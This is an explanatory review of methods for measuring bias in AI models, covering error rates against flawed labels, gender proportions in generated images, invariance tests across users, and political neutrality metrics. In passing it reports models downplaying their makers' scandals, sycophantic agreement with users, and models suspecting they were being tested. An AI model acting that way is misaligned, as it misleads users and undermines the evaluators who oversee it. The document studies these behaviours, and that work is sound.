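All these metrics compare outputs with recorded labels. Hardt and colleagues call such metrics *oblivious* because they depend only on the output, the group and the recorded label. An evaluator cannot use them to check whether the labels are correct.

Suppose two other regions, east and west, each have 1,000 claims, of which 400 are fraudulent. Investigators in the east recorded every fraud. Investigators in the west missed half, so the records list 200 fraudulent claims there as honest. One model flags every real fraud and nothing else. A second model reproduces the records exactly, so it flags 400 claims in the east and 200 in the west.

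| | Model that finds every real fraud | Model that copies the records |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by the records | East 100%, west 50% | East 100%, west 100% |
| False positive rate by the records | East 0%, west 25% | East 0%, west 0% |
| False negative rate by the records | East 0%, west 0% | East 0%, west 0% |
| Real frauds missed | East 0%, west 0% | East 0%, west 50% |

An evaluator with only the records would reject the first model as biased against the west and approve the second. A developer who adjusted the first model until it passed would make it worse. The base rates would also appear from the records to be 40% and 20%, so the definitions would seem to conflict when in reality they do not.

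Like the hospital algorithm calibrated to spending, risk scores calibrated to arrests could mislead if police catch reoffenders from one group more often than those from another. In other cases the label is missing. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Other faults in the data affect some metrics but not others. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's file, which raised the recorded two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed the precision but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among reoffenders or only among non-reoffenders and so does not depend on the mix of the two. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but Chouldechova's base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high,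 because they come from data prepared in the same way.

### Real proportions or equal treatment

An error rate requires a right answer for each case, and a request for a picture of a nurse has none. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, cite government figures showing that women make up 87% of registered nurses and 31% of chief executives in the United States. A model asked for 100 pictures of each could draw 87 female nurses and 31 female executives, matching the real proportions. It could also draw 50 women in each set, showing men and women equally often. Both standards apply only to a set of pictures, so a single picture cannot meet or violate either.

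In *Different Bias Under Different Criteria*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure language models by both equal treatment of the sexes and agreement with real proportions. In one test, "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, such as a secretary and a construction worker, and the model had to choose one or answer "unknown". The researchers calculated how much more often a model chose each occupation for one sex than for the other. The average size of these differences measured balance, with 0 as equal treatment. The researchers also compared the differences with the real share of each sex in the occupation, on a scale where 2 meant a match. Llama 2 7B Chat came closest to equal treatment, at 0.07, but scored only 0.09 on real proportions. GPT-4o mini scored 2.10 on real proportions but had the worst balance, at 0.57.

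The researchers also asked 58 people to pick the least objectionable answers, and their choices were closer to real proportions than to equal treatment. This shows what a small group preferred, but not which answers were correct. The sentences don't establish whom "he" refers to, and statistics about construction workers can't identify the person in a particular sentence, so the correct answer was "unknown". GPT-4o mini gave that answer 0.1% of the time.

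Image models often fail both standards. Women are 48% of American scientists, so real proportions and equal treatment call for nearly the same pictures. Yet Gupta and Brown found that only 1% to 18% of the scientists drawn by four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, were women. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, compared 965 images from commercial models with labour statistics:

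| Occupations | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Mixed | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Mostly female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras, who works for the evaluation company Aymara, concludes that the models exaggerate stereotypes. That is true of the mostly male occupations, but the images contain too many men in every row, including the last. The ranking of models also depends on the standard. Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to equal numbers of men and women, but it was the furthest of the 13 models from the real workforce on the mostly male and mostly female occupations combined.

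Image models differ in which gender they favor. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that prompts such as "a person" mostly produced women from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and men from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Women made up 61.5% of the 3,200 pictures from the two models combined, a fairly even split that doesn't reflect either model's results. Asking for diversity can overcorrect. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), none of Grok-2's ten pictures of chief executives showed a woman at first, but all ten did after the researchers changed the prompt to encourage diversity. All its pictures of nurses showed women under both prompts.

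In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people after users found that it drew black Vikings and Asian Nazis. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which was prompted by the episode, tests facts and fairness with separate questions based on 19 American statistics. A factual question might ask which group has the highest unemployment rate. A fairness question might describe four people by name, age, sex and race and ask which is least likely to have shoplifted. Since the description gives no evidence, the model should favour no group. GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the factual questions about sex and 55% of those about race. It scored 97 out of 100 for fairness. The best image model, DALL-E 3, scored 44 for facts and 91 for fairness.

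Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy and an even spread of answers conflict when both are scored on the same answers. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 out of 1 for evenness. GPT-4o could do well on both measures for sex because they were scored on separate questions. Their fairness score is flawed, however, because a model that drew a man for every prompt would get full marks for treating opposite prompts alike.

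In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of bias in language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring all differences between groups. Some differences are facts, such as the American military draft applying only to men. When the researchers added instructions to avoid bias, models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was.

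Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, put a factual and a moral question about the same people. They wrote 697 scenarios, each with two equally qualified candidates who differed in characteristics such as race, sex or class. One prompt asked who was likely to be chosen, and another asked who should be. The researchers then calculated:

separation = share of equal verdicts on "should" − share of equal verdicts on "likely"

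Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest separation, +0.55. It treated the candidates equally in 79% of the "should" cases, which implies that it did so in about 24% of the "likely" cases. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it usually treated the candidates equally in both kinds of case, and did so slightly more often in the "likely" cases.

Nobody checked the predictions against real decisions, so a high separation does not mean that they were true, and declining to predict may be reasonable caution. The scores also depend heavily on wording. Removing single words such as "should" or "likely" from a simpler prompt moved a model's average by up to 0.46. When a prompt required the models to pick one of two equally qualified candidates, all six favoured the one listed first, so if a test always lists the white man first, a preference for position can look like a racial preference.

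The wording of a text question often shows which standard applies. "What share of nurses are women?" calls for the real figure, and "Which of these two nurses should we hire?" calls for equal treatment. "Draw a nurse" does not indicate either standard. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that makes the choice explicit by setting target proportions before it generates any pictures. A language model looks up the proportions for an occupation and records its sources and confidence. If the statistics are missing or doubtful, the system uses equal shares across skin tones. Someone who chooses real proportions still has to decide which statistic applies. Gupta and Brown used 46% women for "cleaner", but the figure is about 29% for janitors and 89% for maids and housekeepers.

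## The same facts whoever asks

Measuring error rates requires reference labels, which may be missing or wrong, but one test of bias works without them. The evaluator changes a single feature of a request that should not affect the answer, such as the user's sex, and checks whether the factual content changes. If a model gives a bridge's opening year as 1923 when the user is a man and 1932 when the user is a woman, the evaluator does not need the correct date to see that the model treats them differently. A model is *invariant* to a feature if its factual content stays the same when only that feature changes.

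### Comparing the difference with ordinary variation

Let x be a question, and let g and h be two versions of the feature, such as a male and a female user. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same user may get different answers on different days. Invariance therefore requires every answer to be equally likely for both users:

P(answer | x, g) = P(answer | x, h)

A single pair of outputs cannot test this. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time, whoever asks. A man's answer and a woman's answer will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, although the model treats them identically. The evaluator has to subtract the disagreement between repeats of the same request:

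excess = disagreement between users − disagreement between repeats for one user

Repeats for one user also disagree 42% of the time, so the excess is zero. Now suppose the model answers "yes" to 90% of men and 50% of women. Repeats disagree in 18% of pairs for men and 50% for women, an average of 34%, while a man and a woman disagree in 50%. The excess is 16 points. If p and q are the two chances of a "yes", the excess works out as:

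[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

This is zero only when p and q are equal.

Repeating a question measures randomness, but a model may also react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, so the patient's sex had no detectable effect of its own. They also re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' sex and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after they compared the effects with those of paraphrasing. The same method did detect bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

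Counting changed answers is a crude measure. It misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, and it doesn't record the direction of a change. If changing the patient's sex always led to less treatment, while paraphrasing randomly led to either more or less, the two counts could be equal.

### Users from different demographic groups

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They repeated each request with 100 invented user profiles, drawn from a dataset that mirrors the American population in age, sex, occupation and other details. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

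The models averaged 0.86, from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Answers were most alike on the US trade deficit (0.92) and least alike on housing costs (0.82). But a model can choose from hundreds of facts about housing, so its answers would vary even for one user. As a control, the researchers asked each model a question about genetically modified food 100 times with the same profile. Twenty of the 25 models varied more across profiles than across repeats. When the researchers compared only the names of organisations and other entities in the answers, 14 did, about as many as chance would produce. The control covered one topic and one profile, so it is unclear how much of the variation on housing costs came from the profiles.

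The similarity score also mixes facts with style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about border security, with analogies such as showing a library card, and this lowered its score even if the facts were the same. Qwen3-Max began some answers on the same topic with law enforcement and others with the length of the border. Users who got the law enforcement opening were 39 years old on average, and those who got the border length opening were 21. This difference is more worrying than a simpler style, because what an answer puts first can slant it. However, two answers with different figures for the trade deficit would probably score as almost identical.

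Questions with known answers make it possible to measure directly how a user's stated identity affects accuracy. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B the same questions under 18 user identities, such as a teenager, a Hindu or an unemployed person. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones from the model's internal activity, and it did about equally well for every identity. They conclude that a user's identity affects which answer the model gives, not the knowledge it has stored.

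### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

Real users rarely state their demographic group, but a chatbot may have stored a good deal about them from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a Princeton study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account, sending each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models then graded the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no information about which answers had used memory.

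Among the four answers, slant differed more between an answer with memory and one without than between two answers with the same memory setting. The difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. These results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change.

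The average effect of 0.1 points is small, but it could come from every answer moving slightly or from one answer in thirty moving by three points. At least one answer moved that far, when a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. The answer without memory scored 0, while the one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The researchers attribute most of the slant to emphasis. They found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although Nieman Lab's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) quotes their finding that answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often.

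The study may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, since a chatbot can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It also covers both factual questions and requests for voting advice, which deserve different treatment. A user's party has no bearing on how tariffs have affected the country, but someone who asks for voting advice may want an answer that takes account of what they have said before.

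### The language of the request

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) varied the language of the request, using 11 models, 14 topics and 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten under neutral instructions. A classifier trained to separate the first two sets then placed the neutral passages between them. The average place of the neutral passages is the *neutral point*.

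Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Most of the effect of language depended on the topic, so no language shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic. The models shared much of this pattern, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh fairly well (a correlation of 0.61).

But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, so language explains roughly 7.5% of all the variation. The other 88% was among passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the ten requests were worded differently. Part of the language effect may also come from the translations, since the researchers translated each phrase only once. They estimate that changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.28 units, compared with 0.16 for swapping one word for a near-synonym, such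 as "about" for "regarding".

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that some differences are legitimate, because an article about public transport in Portuguese may reasonably mention different institutions from one in Chinese. They argue that their measure allows for this by comparing each neutral passage with the model's own arguments in the same language. But if a model argues one side more forcefully in Thai than in English, the neutral point can move even when the neutral passages have the same content. The study is therefore good evidence that something about political writing changes with language, but weaker evidence that the facts change.

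### Scandals of the model's own maker

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers depend on who or what a question is about. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down the controversies of the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and made 25 kinds of request, such as asking whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was to the company.

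A simple comparison of scores would mislead, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore estimated:

score = average + model + story + grader + type of request ± ½θ + error

The sign is plus when the story is about the model's own maker and minus otherwise. θ is the model's *partiality*. Suppose one company's models score 0.55 on stories about that company and 0.50 on other stories, on a scale from 0 to 1, while impartial models score 0.40 and 0.50 on the same two sets. The partiality is (0.55 − 0.50) − (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15.

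| Company | Partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically significant and the last three are not. At each of the first four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This may be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 included a suspicion of being tested, and these answers were about stories that broke after the models' training data ended.

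The study does not establish why the partiality exists. A company may have trained for it deliberately, or it may be a side effect of training on documents that are favorable to the company. Finke and Casper also consider whether models might develop a goal of protecting their maker without being trained to. The score also does not show which answers were right, because the same partiality would appear if a model were too lenient about its own maker or too harsh about other companies.

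### Agreement with the user's stated belief

The greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 7. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who says they think it is 14. If a model answers 7 to a neutral question but 14 to this user, it fails an invariance test that varies the user's stated belief. Researchers call this tendency to agree *sycophancy*.

On disputed topics, sycophancy is easy to confuse with a fixed opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) separates the two by testing each model with three simulated users: one who agrees with a claim, one who disagrees and one who is undecided. A model that supports the claim with all three has a fixed position, which may be slanted but does not change with the user. A model that sides with each user in turn is sycophantic.

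Researchers tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, in conversations of five turns. When users asked for the model's opinion, the median model was sycophantic on 50% of the topics. When users argued their case without asking for an opinion, the figure rose to 79%. Some of this may be reasonable, since a good argument is relevant to the answer in a way that a bare statement of belief is not. But a model that gives in to arguments for a claim in one conversation and to arguments against it in another is probably not weighing them.

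### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train for invariance directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes the basic method. The model first answers a clean request. Developers then add a misleading cue, such as a user's mistaken belief, and train the model to give the same answer. They do not need reference labels, because the model's first answer serves as the target.

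Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, adapted the idea to politics, using matched requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects. A grader compared each output with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample and gave the highest reward at the midpoint. A model could reach the midpoint by hedging everything, so the researchers multiplied this reward by a score for helpfulness. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 requests:

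| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency (similar framing for both sides) | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency (full answers for both sides) | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, on a separate test by other researchers | 82% | 98% |

The trained model scored higher on all three measures than every leading model in the comparison. The second measure averages the helpfulness of answers graded one at a time, so it does not strictly measure consistency. A model that refused both sides equally would get a low score. The quality of the midpoint also depends on the two samples. If the right-leaning sample is more extreme than the left-leaning one, the model will learn a midpoint that is skewed to the right.

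Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The training worked well when the hint came before the list of possible answers, as it did in the training examples, but two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the effect of wrong hints placed at the end of the request.

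Losing the benefit of correct hints may be acceptable, since a model that can't answer a question without a hint also can't distinguish correct hints from wrong ones. The choice of training target is a more serious problem. The hint named the correct answer in 239 of the training questions. In 144 of these, Gemma, one of the models, had given a different, and therefore wrong, answer without the hint. One version of the method trained Gemma to repeat those wrong answers.

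### A falsehood that everyone hears

A model that gives every user the same wrong opening date for the bridge, 1932, passes the invariance test perfectly. The excess is zero because its answers don't vary between users or between repeats. The thermometer that reads two degrees high is invariant in the same way. Banyas and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not check whether the facts are true.

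Passing also gives no evidence about features that the evaluator did not vary. If a model plays down its maker's scandals equally for all users, a test that varies only the user will miss it. Finke and Casper found this pattern by varying the company.

### The correct voting age for each country

Suppose users in Austria and the United States ask, "How old do I have to be to vote?" A model that knows their locations tells the Austrian 16 and the American 18. Both answers are correct for national elections, but a test that varies only the user's location counts the difference as a failure. A model that told everyone 18 would pass, although it would mislead sixteen-year-old Austrians.

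The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the user's features into relevant ones, r, and irrelevant ones, u. The answer may depend on r but not on u:

P(answer | x, r, u) = P(answer | x, r)

If location is treated as a relevant feature, the test compares Austrians only with other Austrians, and different answers for men and women would still count as a failure. Alternatively, the evaluator can name the country in the question, as in "What is the voting age in Austria?", so that the answer is the same for everyone.

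Somebody still has to decide which features are relevant. Yang and colleagues say their method measures whether a model is sensitive to a feature, not whether it should be. For example, a patient's sex is irrelevant to some diagnoses and essential to others.

Zhang and colleagues built a system in which a language model checks whether removing a user's stated identity would change the information needed for the answer. If it would not, the system deletes the identity. On four tests, this reduced the differences between identities by 77% on average. But if the model wrongly treats sex as relevant to how much pain relief a patient needs, the system will keep that detail and preserve the bias.

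Too little variation can also be an error. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines a model's predictions of how different groups answer opinion surveys, where the group is relevant. On one question, the real gap between people aged 18–29 and those aged 50–64 was 11 points, but changing the age group moved the model's prediction by only 1.7 points.

### What a contradiction proves

If a question has one correct answer and a model gives two users contradictory answers, at least one of them is false. An evaluator can therefore put a lower limit on the error rate without any labels. If a share c of the pairs contradict each other, the average error rate over both sets of answers is at least:

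c / 2

DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the exam questions when the patient's sex changed. If sex was irrelevant to all of them, at least 7.5% of its answers across the two versions were wrong. Paraphrasing the questions gives a similar minimum of about 7%, so the errors are real but are not evidence of sex bias.

There is no matching upper limit, because a model that never contradicts itself could still be wrong every time. The argument also fails when two answers select different true facts. Two lists of facts about housing costs, for example, may leave two users with different impressions, but an evaluator cannot infer that either list contains a falsehood.

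## Neutrality on questions of value

People who agree on every fact about young voters can still disagree about whether sixteen-year-olds ought to vote. The question has no reference label, so an evaluator can't mark a model's answer right or wrong, as they could if the question were what the voting age is in Austria. Someone who wants an unbiased answer to such a question presumably wants *neutrality*, meaning that the answer does not favour a side. Researchers and companies have tried at least six ways of measuring neutrality, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

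### The centre of a political questionnaire

The earliest tests gave models political quizzes written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a common choice, the Political Compass Test. Respondents say how far they agree with 62 statements, and their answers place them on an economic scale and a social one. By this measure, a neutral model scores in the middle of both scales. In January 2023, a team from Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", as Brookings' *The politics of AI* noted.

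The midpoint of a political quiz is a doubtful standard of neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that nobody argues this midpoint is neutral. Its position depends on which statements the quiz includes. A model that strongly backed half of the left-wing statements and half of the right-wing ones could also land there, although it took a side every time. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) add in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that a single left–right axis is not enough. They found that closed models scored much higher than open ones on cultural progressivism in particular.

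Quiz answers also depend on the instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' positions on policy under different instructions, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement. GPT 5.4 averaged 0.80 when the researchers only reworded the instruction, but 0.55 when they told it to answer as a language model.

### Slant as readers perceive it

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Hall and Grimmer (2025) treat a model as neutral if its answers seem to readers to favour neither party. They put 30 political questions to 24 models, showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, and collected 180,126 judgements of which way the answers leaned.

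American respondents saw nearly every language model as leaning left on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using them.

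Many Democrats also saw a lean to the left, so Republican suspicion of technology companies cannot explain the whole result. Westwood and colleagues doubt that readers were mistaking plain facts for slant, because most of the questions were about trade-offs between values. But readers may not notice when an answer omits a view that neither party holds. A refusal may also seem free of slant even though it helps nobody. The researchers present perceived slant as one criterion among several.

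### Equal help for opposed requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model helps both sides equally well. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of lowering the voting age, and the other for an essay against it. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the two outputs for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

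The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The scores are not fully comparable, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any.

The test also ranks models by how often their answers acknowledge opposing views, and the order is different. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of answers. Llama 4, which ranked last for even-handedness, came fourth with 31%, ahead of Gemini. Anthropic admits that the choice of criteria affects the results. If the test required words such as "although" to appear at the same point in both essays, hardly any model would pass.

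It is reasonable to expect a writing assistant to help both sides of a debate equally well, but an assistant that does so may still give an unbalanced answer to a neutral question. For example, a model could write equally good essays for both sides of the voting age debate, yet give only one side's arguments to a user who asks what to think about it.

### The absence of five faults

OpenAI objected that multiple-choice quizzes cover only a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead lists five faults for a grader model to look for in ordinary answers:

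- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when several views are legitimate and the user has not asked for only one
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. All the models showed more bias on charged prompts, especially strongly charged liberal ones.

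OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and even these did not score zero. Either the grader is too strict or the reference answers are slightly biased, and the score is not enough to tell which. A result of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret except by comparison with the score of another model or of the reference answers. The overall score also doesn't measure the direction of bias, so two models that lean opposite ways can get the same score.

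OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

### Coverage of the range of views

An answer could avoid all partisan language and still leave out most of what people think. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) therefore proposes that a model should present the whole range of reasonable answers, a range often called the *Overton window*. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a metric:

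coverage = viewpoints represented in the answer / viewpoints in the window

The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions and vote on each other's statements, then grouped people who voted alike to identify the viewpoints. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their own view. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint rate the answer at least 4 on average. The *OvertonScore* is the average coverage over all questions.

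On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only supporters of stricter laws, who were 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by 5%. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of participants raises the score to about 0.66.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question. The scores may be low partly because the bar for coverage is high, since a reader whose view gets one paragraph out of six may well give the answer a 3.

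Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with scores for perceived slant and found that models with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while omitting most views. But the comparison covered only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can appear more pluralistic by generating more views, including ones nobody supports. The OvertonScore partly avoids this by counting only viewpoints that participants held. Still, Stray and colleagues object that the score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though a longer answer is harder to read and one group's perspective may put off another group.

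### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues propose a definition that takes these drawbacks into account. They define the neutral answer to a disputed question of values as the one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally.

Their graph plots each possible answer as a point. The horizontal axis is approval from the conservative side of an issue and the vertical axis is approval from the liberal side, both from 0 to 1. An answer that everyone dislikes is at the bottom left, and one that only liberals like is at the top left. The answers that cannot be improved for one side without losing approval from the other form the *Pareto frontier*, a line that slopes down from the upper left to the lower right along the outer edge of the points. The neutral answer is where the frontier meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner, along which both sides approve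 equally.

In symbols, let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' approval of answer y to prompt x, and let P(x) be the frontier. The point of *maximum equal approval* is:

y* = the y in P(x) that makes |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)| smallest

The researchers tested the definition on 20 American issues, such as abortion and gun control. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each. In all, 7,434 participants stated their own positions and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The resulting dataset is called PARETO. These are the average approval scores:

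| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT 5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Suppose these averages were eight answers to a single question. The difference between the two sides is the same for Grok's answer and the balanced one, but both sides prefer the balanced one, so Grok's is not on the frontier. Gemini's and Llama's are not on it either, because both sides like Claude's at least as much. Of the five remaining answers, the balanced one has the smallest difference, so it is the neutral answer. The researchers did this for each issue separately, and the balanced answer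 was the neutral one on 60% of them. No other answer was neutral on more than 15%.

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. When people read a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their own side, average approval fell by less than 10% and ratings of fairness fell by at most 2%. Approval fell much more on some issues, such as abortion, where it dropped by 26% among conservatives. One participant rejected the idea of balance on school vouchers, writing that "there are not two sides of this coin".

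GPT 5.4 gave the answer with the largest lean among the five default answers, but its balanced answer had almost none. An instruction can apparently remove much of a model's slant, which agrees with what Westwood and colleagues found.

Both sides might approve of an answer that is untrue or incomplete, such as one that flatters them or ignores a third position. Stray and colleagues hypothesize that the need to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy. The measured frontier is only the best of eight answers, and a better one may exist. Still, the definition works for any dispute whose sides researchers can identify, not only those between left and right.

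### Two verdicts on OpenAI's models

In 2026 two large tests reached opposite conclusions about OpenAI's models. The Washington Post put political questions to six models in June and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* report the results:

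| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | one answer | the rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 supported policies including higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. The published percentages are all consistent with a 30-question test, in which one answer would change a score by more than three percentage points.

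Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but they are balanced in different ways. Gemini usually gives both sides in the same answer. Grok takes one side in 73% of its answers and is fairly balanced overall only because the side it takes varies.

A study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's GPT and five other models as writing assistants. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts, and worded each combination neutrally, positively and negatively. This gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in all. On 77 of the 107 issues, at least half of GPT's texts in response to neutral prompts were neutral or balanced. Chalmers announced the results in October in *Five out of six AI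 chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

| | Washington Post | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Sweden |
| Request | Political questions | 77 kinds of writing task |
| Maximum length | 30 words | 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words |
| OpenAI model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, version of May 2026 |
| Scoring | Left, right or both | For the proposal, against it or neutral |

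The 30-word limit that AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports probably affects whether models present both sides. A model may use those words for its main argument and leave out objections it would have room for in an essay. Gemini's results show that 30 words can be enough to cover both sides, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation.

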